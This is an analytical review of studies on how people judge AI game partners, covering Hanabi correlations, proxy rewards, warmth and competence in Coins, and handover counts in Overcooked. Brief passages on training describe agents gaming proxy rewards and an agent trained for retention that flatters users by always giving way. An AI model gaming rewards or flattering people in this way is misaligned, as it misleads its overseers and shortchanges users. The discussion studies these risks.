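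### How many observations are there?

Siu and colleagues report p-values for the correlations but no confidence intervals. The width of an interval depends on what counts as one observation. The 241 players each rated two agents, giving 482 sets of ratings, but each AI-only measurement has eight values, one per agent. The table shows approximate 95% intervals for three possible correlations.

| Correlation | 482 sets of ratings | 8 agents | 7 agents (without RandomBot) |
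|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22 to 0.38 | −0.51 to 0.83 | −0.59 to 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 to 0.65 | −0.18 to 0.92 | −0.28 to 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.46 to 0.99 |

The first column applies only to how more people would rate these same eight agents. The purpose of the study was to predict ratings of a new agent, which requires the wider intervals. Even these are probably too narrow, because three of the eight agents are versions of Off-Belief Learning and resemble each other.

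Psychologists have the same problem when they use words and pictures in experiments. Brysbaert and Debeer (2025), in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, illustrate it with invented data in which ten young and ten old people rate ten young faces. The young people give higher ratings, and the difference is significant if each person counts as one observation (p = .029). Most of the difference comes from a single face, so it is no longer significant if each face counts as one observation instead (p = .106). The p-value rises to .144 when both people and faces are treated as random samples.

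Adding participants doesn't make up for having few agents. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) reports simulated brain-imaging experiments in which the items shown to people varied moderately in their effects. Allowing for differences between items reduced the standardised effect by 17% with 16 people and 64 items, and by 67% with 64 people and 16 items. Siu and colleagues had 241 people and eight agents. Showing different people different agents helps a little, but about 60 people still met each agent.

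With so few agents, a strong correlation can easily arise by chance. For eight agents, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to reach the usual threshold for significance. The researchers examined eleven measurements, including the human-AI score. If all eleven were unrelated to preference and to each other, at least one would pass the threshold about 43% of the time. The players also answered several questions, which adds more opportunities for a chance correlation.

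### One random player can reverse a correlation

RandomBot is a useful check on the questionnaire, since something would be wrong if people liked it. But it differs so much from the other seven that it can determine a correlation almost alone. It discards known playable cards at a rate of 4.1%, while the others range from 0.0% to 0.5%.

The agent table shows how much one extreme agent can change a correlation. Across all eight agents, the correlation between action entropy and self-play score is −0.54, which suggests that varied play is bad. Removing RandomBot changes it to +0.63, which suggests the opposite, and removing HolmesBot as well lowers it to +0.14. Both measurements are AI-only, but an extreme agent can distort a correlation between an AI-only measurement and human ratings just as easily.

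The entropy of moves and responses has a related weakness. RandomBot and HolmesBot have the lowest values, 4.11 and 4.27, and the others range from 4.58 to 4.76. Siu and colleagues attribute the two low values to games that ended early, before the players had faced many different situations. A correlation between entropy and preference could therefore simply reflect people's dislike of losing quickly.

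Siu and colleagues calculated the correlations both with and without RandomBot, which is the right precaution. But about a quarter of the 241 players presumably had RandomBot as one of their two partners, and we can learn little from those players' final comparison about what separates a good partner from a mediocre one.

The best test would be to fix a prediction formula in advance, apply it to agents that were not used to choose it, and then have people play with those agents. Siu and colleagues had no agents that imitate people, because the developers of the ones they considered had not released them. Dizdarević and colleagues have since made such agents available as test partners, and have tried them with Off-Belief Learning and an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. Cross-play with human-like partners might predict preference better than cross-play with whichever bots are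 available.

### What could go wrong in training

Using a measurement to choose among existing agents is safer than rewarding an agent for scoring well on it. An agent rewarded only for action entropy would do best by using every kind of move equally often, which is roughly what RandomBot does. An agent that trains with a copy of itself and is penalised for discarding cards it knows are playable could learn to give fewer hints, because players can't make that error if they don't know which cards are playable.

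*Correlated Proxies* (2024) studies this problem in general. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan call a measurable reward a proxy if it correlates with the true goal in the situations that some existing behaviour produces. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive roughly as people do. When they trained a controller to maximise speed, the correlation broke down and journeys became worse than under the original driving. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in training a language model on human feedback.

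Their remedy is to penalise the agent for moving into unfamiliar situations. It maximises

proxy reward − λ × √(χ² distance from the existing behaviour)

where the distance compares how often the old and new behaviour reach each situation and take each action. The theory sets λ at σ√(1 − r²). Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the existing behaviour, and r is its correlation with the true goal. A perfect proxy needs no penalty, and a weak one needs a large one. In Hanabi, the existing behaviour could be ordinary human play.

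Siu and colleagues' results can't be used for the r in this formula, because their correlations compare whole agents, while the formula needs a correlation between rewards for individual moves within one kind of play. To estimate it, researchers would have to ask people about single moves, and the estimate would be uncertain. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, deal with part of that uncertainty by training an agent for the worst true reward that fits a given correlation. Their agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all five test environments. But a correlation measured in human play still doesn't limit how badly an agent could do in situations that human play never reaches.

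### Changing one part of the algorithm

Siu and colleagues' eight agents differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences mattered to people. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Human-AI Collaboration* by building five versions of a single algorithm. In their game, a person and an AI steer around a circular area and catch moving targets worth up to 15 points. The team tries to score as much as possible, but the screen also shows each partner's score.

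Each of the 287 participants played with two of the five agents. They played a three-minute round with each agent when at most five targets could appear at once, and another with each when the limit was 15. After playing with both agents at each limit, they rated them and chose the one they preferred. The percentages show how often participants chose each agent over the other one they played with.

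| Agent | How it picks targets | Chosen, limit of 5 | Chosen, limit of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans for the most points and ignores the human's plans | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone any target the human is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but keeps to the half of the area without the human | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses between targets for about as long as the human does | 50% | 54% |
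| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

Teams lost few or no points when the agent considered the human. With few targets, teams scored most with the Ignorant agent and almost as much with the Omit agent. With many targets, the Omit agent's teams were slightly ahead, though not significantly. The Omit agent differs from the Ignorant one only in taking account of the human's targets, so this must be why 82% of players who compared the two with few targets preferred Omit.

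Mayer and colleagues then modelled players' choices using the two partners' scores, the gap between those scores, how often the AI stole a target that the human was pursuing, and how often their paths crossed. Players were less likely to choose an agent when the score gap was larger, with a coefficient of −0.30 with few targets (95% interval −0.58 to 0.00) and −0.47 with many (−0.75 to −0.20). Stealing also made players less likely to choose an agent, but the effect was clear only with few targets (−0.75, from −1.11 to −0.35). The researchers interpret the effect of the score gap as inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal points that is stronger when players are behind.

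The results for the Delay agent are a reason to doubt this. It differs from the Omit agent only in its pauses, which were meant to keep the AI from outscoring the human through speed alone. If players mainly wanted equal scores, they should have preferred Delay, but 77% preferred Omit when there were few targets and 65% did when there were many. About 29 people compared each pair, so only the first result is clear. People may dislike being outscored because it leaves them little to do, and a partner that pauses doesn't make their part more interesting.

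Mayer and colleagues also conclude that the partners' scores themselves did not drive preference, but their evidence is inconclusive. A Bayes factor compares how well models with and without an effect fit the data, and values near 1 favour neither. The factors for the human and AI scores lie between 0.8 and 1.4. The effects of these scores are also hard to separate from that of the gap, because whenever the AI is ahead, the gap is its score minus the human's.

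The results are discouraging for predicting preference without people. The five measurements from the game record correctly predicted 62% of choices, even though they came from the same games that players were judging. Always predicting the more popular agent in each pair would have been right about 70% of the time, assuming equal numbers of players per pair. That figure is slightly inflated because the same choices are used to identify the favourites and to test the predictions, but it suggests that the agents differed in ways that mattered to people and that the measurements did not capture. Players' own ratings predicted 81% to 84% of choices, but players gave those ratings just before choosing, and rating an agent as "fun to play with" is almost stating a preference.

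The finding about unequal scores can't carry over directly to Hanabi, where the players share one score. Even in the game that produced the finding, people's favourite agent depended on how many targets there were. The Bottom-Feeder was the most popular agent when targets were scarce, because it left the valuable ones to the human. When there were plenty for both, it wasted its time on targets worth almost nothing, and only the Ignorant agent was less popular.

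## Letting players keep or leave a partner

In the studies described so far, players said which partner they preferred, but their answers did not affect who they played with next. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), some players finished a round with an AI partner and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Economists call a preference inferred from such a choice a revealed preference. Other players gave stated preferences about the same four agents, which allows a rough comparison of the two methods.

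### A game where players can take from each other

In Coins, two players of different colours walk around a small room where coins of both colours appear at random. Each player has a separate score and can pick up any coin. Under the original rules, your partner loses 2 points when you take a coin of their colour. The researchers also used a version that adds 2 to every payoff, so nobody can lose points.

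| Coin you pick up | Original rules (you / partner) | Changed rules (you / partner) |
|---|---|---|
| Your own colour | +1 / 0 | +3 / +2 |
| Your partner's colour | +1 / −2 | +3 / 0 |

Under the original rules, a player who takes every coin in reach adds nothing to the pair's total on average. Each coin earns the player 1 point, but half of the coins cost the partner 2, so the average gain is 1 − ½ × 2 = 0. The pair does best when both players take only their own colour, because each coin then adds a full point, but either player can gain by also taking the partner's coins.

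### Making agents kind or selfish, steady or clumsy

McKee and colleagues trained the agents in self-play to maximise

own points × cos θ + partner's points × sin θ

A selfish agent (θ = 0°) gives weight only to its own points, while a prosocial one (θ = 45°) weights both players' points equally. Only the prosocial agents learned to leave their partner's coins alone. The researchers then made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its moves with random ones. This gave them four agents: selfish or prosocial, and steady or clumsy.

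They expected these changes to affect perceived warmth (good intent) and competence (ability), two judgements that people quickly make about anyone they meet. After each round, players rated on five-point scales how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" their partner was. The warmth score was the average of the first two ratings, and the competence score was the average of the last two.

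The changes mostly worked as planned. In the first experiment, where ratings evidently ran from 0 to 4, players gave prosocial agents an average of 2.52 for warmth and selfish ones 0.75. They gave steady agents an average of 2.53 for competence and clumsy ones 2.00. But they also rated the selfish agents somewhat more competent than the prosocial ones (2.42 against 2.10), so the two judgements were not fully separate.

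### Two experiments with questions and one with a choice

The first experiment had 101 participants and used the original rules, and the second had 99 and used the changed rules. In both, each person played 12 one-minute rounds and rated their partner after each one. After every second round, they also said which of their last two partners they preferred, so that by the end they had compared every pair of agents once. They earned ten cents per point in the first experiment and two cents in the second.

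The third experiment had 301 participants, used the changed rules and replaced the question about preference with a choice:

1. The participant learned the game alone, then played one round with a randomly selected agent.
2. They rated the agent on the same four qualities.
3. Only then did they learn that there would be another round, which they could play alone or with the same agent.
4. They played that round as they had chosen, again for money.

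Each person met only one agent. McKee, Bai and Fiske explain in the journal version of the paper, *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2024), that earlier partners and tiredness could otherwise have influenced the choice.

Ratings take less effort to collect, but they are also easier to give carelessly. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, for example, 73 people rated statements such as "The agent's behavior was frustrating" after each round of Overcooked. Their ratings didn't affect who they played with, because everyone played one round with each of the six kinds of agent. Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. In the third Coins experiment, by contrast, a participant who tried to please the researchers could lose money and spend a minute with an annoying partner.

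### Warmth predicted preference better than the score did

McKee and colleagues put warmth, competence and the player's own score into one statistical model for each experiment. The table gives odds ratios with 95% intervals. When one measurement is a standard deviation higher and the other two stay the same, an odds ratio of 2 means the odds of a player preferring or keeping the agent are twice as high, and a ratio below 1 means they are lower.

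| Measurement | Experiment 1 (stated) | Experiment 2 (stated) | Experiment 3 (choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 3.02 (2.54 to 3.60) | 5.56 (4.74 to 6.74) | 2.27 (1.65 to 3.16) |
| Player's own score | 2.13 (1.82 to 2.50) | 1.50 (1.31 to 1.71) | 1.47 (1.09 to 1.98) |
| Competence | 0.85 (0.75 to 0.96) | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.91) | not significant (p = .44) |

Warmth had the largest effect in all three experiments, and the score also mattered in each. The main text of the 2022 paper describes competence as significant in the third experiment too, but its appendix gives p = .44, and the journal version corrects the text.

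The comparison favours warmth over the score in two ways. Players could see only the last three coins that anyone had picked up, not their running total, so they did not know exactly how many points they had earned with an agent. Players also gave their ratings just before choosing, as in Mayer and colleagues' study, so a high warmth rating may partly mean that they liked the agent. Someone who had just called an agent cold might have felt they should leave it. The researchers could test for this by letting half of the participants choose before rating.

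The score alone explained 36% of the variation in preference in the first experiment, under the original rules, but only 21% in the second, under the changed ones. The new rules may explain the drop. Under them, a selfish partner earns the human 2 points whenever it happens to take a coin of its own colour, so a partner that seems cold can still raise the human's score.

#### Why would people prefer a less competent partner?

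In the first two experiments, players liked an agent slightly less if they considered it more competent. McKee and colleagues did not expect this. One possible reason they give is that the instructions made the game seem competitive, so players saw selfishness as skill. The higher competence ratings for selfish agents fit this explanation.

McKee and colleagues define competence as how effectively someone achieves their own interests. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, instead defines it by whether an AI meets its users' needs. Under the first definition, an agent in Coins can be very competent by taking the human's coins. A player has good reason to prefer a clumsy selfish partner to an efficient one, and players did so in all three experiments. But the model already accounts for the points players lost, so those losses alone probably do not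 explain the effect.

### What changes when the players share one score

In Overcooked and Hanabi, both players get the same score, so an agent cannot gain by taking points from its partner. An incompetent partner also directly lowers the human's score. The preference for less competent agents should therefore not carry over to these games, and people may value competence much more. Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues found in *Social perception in Human-AI teams* that both warmth and competence predicted how receptive people were to an AI teammate.

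Warmth probably still matters when partners share a score, but players have to judge it from other behaviour. In Overcooked, a partner can seem considerate by making way or helping with the soup the human wants to cook. In Hanabi, it can do so by acting on the human's hints.

The target-catching game that Mayer and colleagues used lies between the two kinds of game. When targets were scarce, players rated the agent that ignored their plans about as competent as two of the more considerate agents, but they chose it far less often. They often wrote in their comments that it was not a good teammate. Players evidently chose partners on more than apparent competence, even though the aim was to earn points together.

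### What a choice to stay or leave can't show

#### It depends on the alternative

A player who leaves an agent may simply think that playing alone will pay better. In the third experiment, about 18 coins should have appeared per round:

121 squares × 0.0005 coins per square per step × 300 steps ≈ 18

If a solo round has the same supply of coins, in both colours, a player fast enough to collect them all earns 18 × 3 = 54 points. With a partner, the player earns 9 × 3 + 9 × 2 = 45 points if both take only their own colour and miss none, so a fast player who cares only about money should leave even the kindest agent.

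Most players were evidently not that fast, since the average bonus of $1.25 for two rounds works out at about 31 points per round. A slower player gains more from having a partner, because the partner picks up coins the player would have missed, and each of those coins can earn the player 2 points. The decision to stay or leave therefore depends partly on the player's own speed.

The choice would have been even harder to interpret under the original rules, where a partner's coins either earn the human nothing or take away 2 points. Anyone who wanted only money would always have played alone. McKee and colleagues changed the rules because people react more strongly to losses than to gains, but the change also gave players a financial reason to keep the partner.

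Games with a shared score can't always be played alone. Hanabi needs at least two players, and one cook can't finish a soup in Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen. Researchers could instead let people choose between keeping their current partner and switching to an unknown new one. This would be closer to what designers want to know, since someone who dislikes one AI system can often try another.

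#### It may reward an agent that lets the human win

In Coins, you score the most with a partner that never takes your coins and lets you take its own. Under the changed rules, taking a coin that your partner would have collected earns you 3 points instead of 2, and your partner gets nothing instead of 3. If a player stays with a prosocial agent, we can't tell from the choice alone whether they want to cooperate with it or exploit it.

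The comments from the first experiment include both attitudes. One player wrote of a clumsy partner, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy", but also felt bad about it. Another felt guilty and tried not to take many points from an agent that was too nice. Bazazi et al. (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, note that earlier research found people more likely to exploit AI than humans. Researchers could use the log to count how many of the agent's coins people took after deciding to stay.

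Training agents to maximise the chance that people keep them would make this problem worse. It could produce a partner that flatters its user by always giving way. In a game with a shared score, that agent might leave all the satisfying jobs to the human even when the team needed its help.

#### It does not give the reason

A yes-or-no choice contains little information, because someone who barely tolerates an agent and someone who loves it both stay. The 301 participants in the third experiment made one choice each, while the 101 in the first made six comparisons each, so the third experiment had about three times as many people but produced about half as many answers.

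Researchers can recover some of the reasons by asking for them, as Mayer and colleagues did when they had players explain their preferences in writing. They can also compare choices with scores. In the third Coins experiment, the model that uses only the score gives

odds of staying = 0.16 × 1.06^score

By this formula, roughly a third of people who earned 20 points would stay, and roughly 60% of those who earned 40. Players who had earned more with an agent were more willing to keep it, but many high scorers still chose to leave.

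### Did people choose as others said they would?

Stated and revealed preferences favoured the same kinds of agent. In all three experiments, people preferred the prosocial agents to the selfish ones. McKee and colleagues conclude that stated preferences are not entirely "cheap talk" and are worth collecting because they are so easy to gather.

This is reassuring, but no participant did both. The two groups agreed about four very different agents, which doesn't show that a particular person's answer predicts what that person will do. The first two experiments also compared one agent with another, while the third compared an agent with playing alone. Siu and colleagues' Hanabi players stated a strong preference for one bot, but they never had to pick one for another game. Offering them a paid seventh game with the bot of their choice would have tested how much the preference meant to them.

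### Later studies of partner choice

More recent studies have let people choose between humans and AI. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which people exchanged messages before choosing a partner. Players who did not know which candidates were bots did not favour the bots, even though the bots were more trustworthy than the humans. They often credited humans with the bots' good behaviour, and people can choose well only if they know which partner behaved well.

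Samson and Zaleśkiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, used a trust game, in which a player decides how much to entrust to a partner who may not give a fair share back. They varied how warm and competent the partner appeared to 400 US participants. Participants trusted AI less than humans overall, especially when it seemed low in warmth. Because the researchers varied warmth themselves, the study is better evidence that warmth affects behaviour than a correlation with players' own ratings would be.

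A label alone can also change who people work with. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played in groups of three, where any two could agree on how to split 12 points. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human. When players labelled "Human" faced one opponent with each label and made a two-person deal, they made it with the "Human" opponent 62.9% of the time.

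They had no clear financial reason to do so. Among all players who faced one "AI" and one "human" opponent, those who made a two-person deal kept an average of 5.37 points with the "AI" and 5.26 with the "human", a difference that could be chance. Both sides had to accept each deal, so these figures do not measure one person's free choice. But they give researchers a practical reason to hide or randomise labels when people choose between human and AI teammates, because people may otherwise reject an agent because of its label, however it plays.

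## Counting how much partners rely on each other's actions

People may keep a partner because the two work well together or because the partner stays out of their way. The team's score can't distinguish these cases. To look for the difference, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, used the behaviour log to count how often one player made use of something the other had done. Unlike ratios of valuable actions and measures of movement or pot use, which describe each player separately, this count describes the interaction between them.

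The researchers found that teams of people and well-known Overcooked agents often made soups with very few such exchanges. They conclude that reward alone can't show whether a team is cooperating. That is probably right, but their numbers are weaker evidence for it than the researchers suggest.

### Actions as lists of facts

The count relies on STRIPS, a notation for planning problems that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. STRIPS describes the world as a set of facts that are true, such as "the counter is empty". An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before a player can take it, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. A planning problem consists of the possible facts and actions, the starting facts and the goal facts.

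Planning programs use this notation to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Biswas and colleagues instead translate a finished game into it, so that they can trace which action made a later one possible. Here are three actions with one onion:

| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puts the onion on the counter | A holds the onion; the counter is empty | The onion is on the counter; A's hands are empty | A holds the onion; the counter is empty |
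| B picks up the onion | The onion is on the counter; B's hands are empty | B holds the onion; the counter is empty | The onion is on the counter; B's hands are empty |
| B puts the onion in the pot | B holds the onion; the pot has room | The onion is in the pot; B's hands are empty | B holds the onion |

An interdependence is a pair of actions by different players in which the first creates a condition that the second uses. If player j acts at time t and player i acts k steps later, the definition is

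add(j's action at t) ⊆ pre(i's action at t + k)

where "add" is the set of facts that an action makes true, "pre" is its set of preconditions, and ⊆ means "is contained in". Player j is the giver and player i is the receiver. A's putting down the onion and B's picking it up form an interdependence. B's picking it up and putting it in the pot do not, because B did both.

Read literally, the formula is too strict because it requires B to need every effect of A's action. Putting down the onion also empties A's hands, which B doesn't need. The researchers' algorithm checks for a match with any one effect, which must be what they meant.

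### Constructive interdependence

An interdependence is constructive if it meets three conditions:

- The object ends up as part of the goal. An onion has to end up in a soup that the team delivers.
- The giver does not get the object back later in the same state.
- The receiver did not already have the object in that state earlier.

The first condition makes it "goal-reaching" and the other two make it "non-looping". Anything else, such as passing an onion back and forth, is non-constructive.

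Suppose a log contains these lines:

| Step | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Takes an onion from the dispenser | |
| 14 | Puts it on the middle counter | |
| 17 | | Picks it up |
| 19 | | Puts it in the pot |

Steps 14 and 17 form one interdependence. If A passes two more onions this way and B serves the soup, the team earns 20 points and has three constructive interdependencies. If time runs out before B serves the soup, none of the three is constructive.

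Now suppose A and B each fetch three onions, fill a pot, and plate and serve the soup without touching anything the other has handled. They earn 40 points, and their count is zero.

The rules can misjudge a handover. If A carries an onion all the way to the pot, then sets it down there for B to drop in, the handover saves no work but counts as constructive. Useful handovers can also be misclassified. In a longer version of the paper, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) describe a nurse who hands over a medical kit to free her hands, then takes it back to treat a victim. This exchange counts as looping unless someone adds a label to the kit's state to mark the transfer as temporary.

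The log translation also covers only what players do with objects, so a cook who steps aside to let a partner through adds nothing to the count. If A fills a pot and B serves the soup, B has relied on A, but whether this counts depends on how the programmer writes the facts about the pot. The paper's own Overcooked example is an onion passed over a counter.

### Four agents in two kitchens

Biswas and colleagues tested four kinds of agent that earlier researchers had built to work with strangers: COLE, maximum-entropy, hidden-utility and fictitious co-play. They tested the agents in Forced Coordination, a kitchen that requires cooperation, and Counter Circuit, where one cook can do everything alone.

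The agents played with copies of themselves, with learned imitations of human players and, in Counter Circuit, with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter. The researchers also recruited 36 students to play with the agents. Of these, 23 had never played Overcooked, and five took part in a pilot. After a practice round, each participant played 16 one-minute rounds with the trained agents.

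These are the averages per round with people:

| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Constructive | Non-constructive | Forced Coordination: points | Constructive | Non-constructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 6.29 | 56.9 | 11.37 | 2.87 |
| Maximum-entropy | 50.0 | 0.92 | 1.28 | 44.1 | 8.69 | 2.76 |
| Hidden-utility | 41.1 | 1.38 | 2.13 | 60.6 | 12.05 | 3.08 |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 35.3 | 7.06 | 3.44 |

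In Counter Circuit, COLE and its human partners delivered nearly four soups a round with fewer than two constructive interdependencies. In Forced Coordination, they delivered fewer soups but had more than eleven constructive interdependencies. The correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward reliably indicates cooperation only in kitchens that require it.

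### In a divided kitchen, the count repeats the score

The result for Forced Coordination is close to simple arithmetic. As *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the layout, one side has the ingredients and dishes, and the other has the pots and the serving area. Every soup needs three onions and a dish, so four objects must cross the counter for each 20 points:

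constructive interdependencies = 4 × points / 20 = points / 5

For the four agents in the table, this formula predicts counts of 11.4, 8.8, 12.1 and 7.1, and the published counts are 11.37, 8.69, 12.05 and 7.06. In this kitchen the count is the score in different units, so it can't show that better teams cooperate more. If single rounds followed the formula as closely as the averages do, the correlation would be near 1. It is unclear why the researchers got 0.81.

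In the games without people, the counts match the scores less well. COLE earned 200 points with a copy of itself, which should take 40 handovers, but the published count is 30.43. The maximum-entropy agent has the same two constructive counts (1.05 and 29.5) with a copy of itself as with the imitation human, even though the scores differ. At least one of these is probably a copying error, so the AI-only figures need some caution.

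Reward matches the count in Forced Coordination only because Overcooked rewards nothing but finished soups. *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) used a game that also rewards partial success, so agents can earn reward without cooperating even when the task requires cooperation. Each agent earns a reward for reaching an exit. In layouts where one agent has to block a laser so that another can pass, the average share of agents reaching an exit rose as high as 29%, but the whole team succeeded in at most 0.4% of games.

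### Were these high-scoring teams?

Counter Circuit is therefore the real test, and most of the scores there were not high. Carroll and colleagues estimated that one person alone could earn roughly 180 points in 1,200 steps in this kitchen, or 60 in 400. If a one-minute round has about 400 steps, only COLE's teams beat a cook working alone, so the scores already suggested a problem with the other three agents. In the tomato study, those three training methods had all earned more than twice as much with people in this kitchen as they did here, though those games may have been longer or faster.

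Teams with equal scores can differ widely in how much the partners rely on each other, most clearly in games without people. In Counter Circuit, COLE and the hidden-utility agent each earned 120 points when paired with a copy of themselves, but COLE had 10.23 constructive interdependencies and the hidden-utility agent had 1.82. When paired with people, COLE had both the highest score and the most constructive interdependencies.

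Players have more chances to pass things in a longer or more productive game, so dividing the count by the number of soups is fairer. The next table does this for Counter Circuit, using the published averages.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With an imitation human | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 1.71 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Maximum-entropy | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Hidden-utility | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
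| Fictitious co-play | 0.00 | 1.20 | 0.86 |

Three of the four agents' teams exchanged more per soup when the agent played with a person than with a copy of itself, so their low counts can't be a failure specific to cooperating with humans. Only COLE's teams exchanged less. Dividing by soups also changes the ranking. The fictitious co-play agent's teams scored lowest with people but had the most constructive interdependence per soup.

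### Does working separately count as cooperation?

Two cooks who each make whole soups contribute independently to a shared total, which researchers who classify teamwork call pooled interdependence. Biswas and colleagues say they measure only sequential and reciprocal interdependence, where one player's action feeds into another's. A low count therefore means that players seldom used each other's work. They may still have cooperated, since cooks working separately have to coordinate to choose different pots and stay out of each other's way.

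A cook who ignores its partner can produce the same log as one who has sensibly taken charge of half the kitchen. Molinghen and colleagues make this objection to any measure calculated after the game, because a low value may mean either that the team didn't need to cooperate or that it tried and failed.

Working separately may also be the best plan. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) notes that many different joint plans in Overcooked earn similar rewards. This is harder to argue for Counter Circuit, which was designed so that passing onions works better than carrying them round. But passing helps only if the partner picks the onions up, so carrying them may be the sensible choice with an unreliable partner. With the imitation humans, the two agents with the fewest constructive interdependencies scored highest, at 160 and 140 points, while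 the other two each scored 100.

### Onions that nobody picked up

An agent's reaction when its partner starts passing is better evidence. Biswas and colleagues counted how many triggers the agents ignored, where a trigger is an action that could start an interdependence, such as putting an onion on the counter.

With the scripted cook, COLE ignored 89% of triggers and the maximum-entropy agent ignored 76%. These two averaged about two soups a game. The hidden-utility and fictitious co-play agents ignored every trigger and delivered no soup, so their failure was as clear from the score as from the log. The hidden-utility agent's result is surprising because Yu and colleagues' version had passed onions across this counter more than its rivals. The agent may have learned to pass onions without learning to receive them, or the two versions may differ.

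With people in Counter Circuit, the agents ignored between 70% and 98% of triggers. Some of these triggers may not have been offers, since a player may put down an onion just to free their hands for a dish. In Forced Coordination, where the team could not make soup without handovers, the agents still ignored 37% to 41% of triggers, which gives a rough baseline. The large gap between the two kitchens is the study's best evidence that these agents respond poorly to a partner who wants to pass them something.

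### What would be a fair comparison?

Whether a count of 1.89 is low depends on the baseline, and one fair baseline would be pairs of people in the same kitchen. If they also averaged about two constructive interdependencies a round, the agents' count would not show a fault in the agents. The study has no human pairs, but the published algorithm could count the handovers in the recordings of human pairs that Carroll and colleagues kept, 15 in Counter Circuit and 12 in Forced Coordination. Those pairs were fairly competent, because Carroll and colleagues dropped any that scored less than one person could alone.

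The human pairs used as a baseline should also have had as much practice as the human-AI teams. McDonald and Gonzalez recorded 18 human pairs in Cramped Room who, unlike their human-AI teams, improved steadily over 20 rounds. A baseline taken from the first round could therefore differ a lot from one taken from the twentieth.

The other fair baseline is the best plan for the layout. Biswas and colleagues nearly provide this baseline with what they call an upper bound, the number of constructive interdependencies when both players follow the passing plan. It should be the same for all four agents, since none of them takes part, but the published values are 4.4 for COLE, 6.6 for maximum-entropy and 0 for the other two. Perhaps the researchers scaled the bound to the number of soups each agent's team delivered, but a bound of zero doesn't measure what a good team would do.

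Finding the best plan is difficult. Carroll and colleagues could run their near-optimal planner in only two of their five kitchens. Molinghen and colleagues avoid part of the problem by asking only whether every way of winning a layout of their laser game within a time limit involves one agent helping another. They translate the layout into a logical formula and use a solver to check this. The equivalent in Overcooked would be to check whether a team can deliver, say, six soups in a minute without a handover. The answer depends on the target, because delivering one soup in Counter Circuit never requires cooperation, but reaching the highest possible score might.

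### Paying agents to pass

Biswas and colleagues also tried using the count in training. They retrained three of the agents with the reward

task reward + 0.3 × constructive interdependence

Over 5 million steps, constructive interdependence rose while the task reward stayed about the same as in ordinary training. The researchers take this as a sign that agents can learn to cooperate without losing task reward. But if the agents passed more items without earning more points, the extra handovers did not make the team more productive. An agent could also collect this bonus with the pointless relay beside the pot. More practice at passing might still help the agents play with people who like to pass, but the researchers did not test the retrained agents with people.

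### What the players thought

After each round, participants rated six statements from 1 to 5. In Counter Circuit, they agreed slightly that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together (average 3.33) and had tried to work with them (3.31). Both averages are significantly above the neutral 3, though the test treats all 169 rounds as independent.

Biswas and colleagues think these ratings conflict with the logs, and take this as a reason not to rely on players' opinions alone. The players may have noticed things the count leaves out, such as a partner who moved aside or looked after the other pot. The ratings and the logs also agree in one respect. The 24 people in the comparison between kitchens found their partners more responsive in Forced Coordination (p = .035), where the agents ignored far fewer triggers.

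The researchers designed the questionnaire to find out whether rounds with more interdependence felt more cooperative. They had ratings and logs for the same rounds, but they report only the averages. Correlating the ratings with interdependence across rounds, with the score held constant, would show whether players prefer a partner who uses their onions to one who cooks its own soup.

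## Measuring what players understand from a partner's hints

In Overcooked, a log shows directly when one cook uses an onion the other has passed. Hanabi players mostly pass information, and the log shows which cards a hint pointed to but not how the other player interpreted it. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) estimates that interpretation from failed plays, which cost the team a life.

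A raw count of failed plays is hard to interpret because it depends on how many risks players take. Someone who plays only cards that are certain to fit will never fail, however badly their partners communicate. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) counted plays that the player should have known were wrong, but this count leaves out every uncertain play.

### From failures to a gap

For each card someone plays, Fukushima and colleagues calculate a literal failure probability. This is the chance that the card fails, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. It leaves out any guess about why the partner gave a hint. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually failed:

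convention gap = (p̂₁ + … + p̂_N) / N − (y₁ + … + y_N) / N

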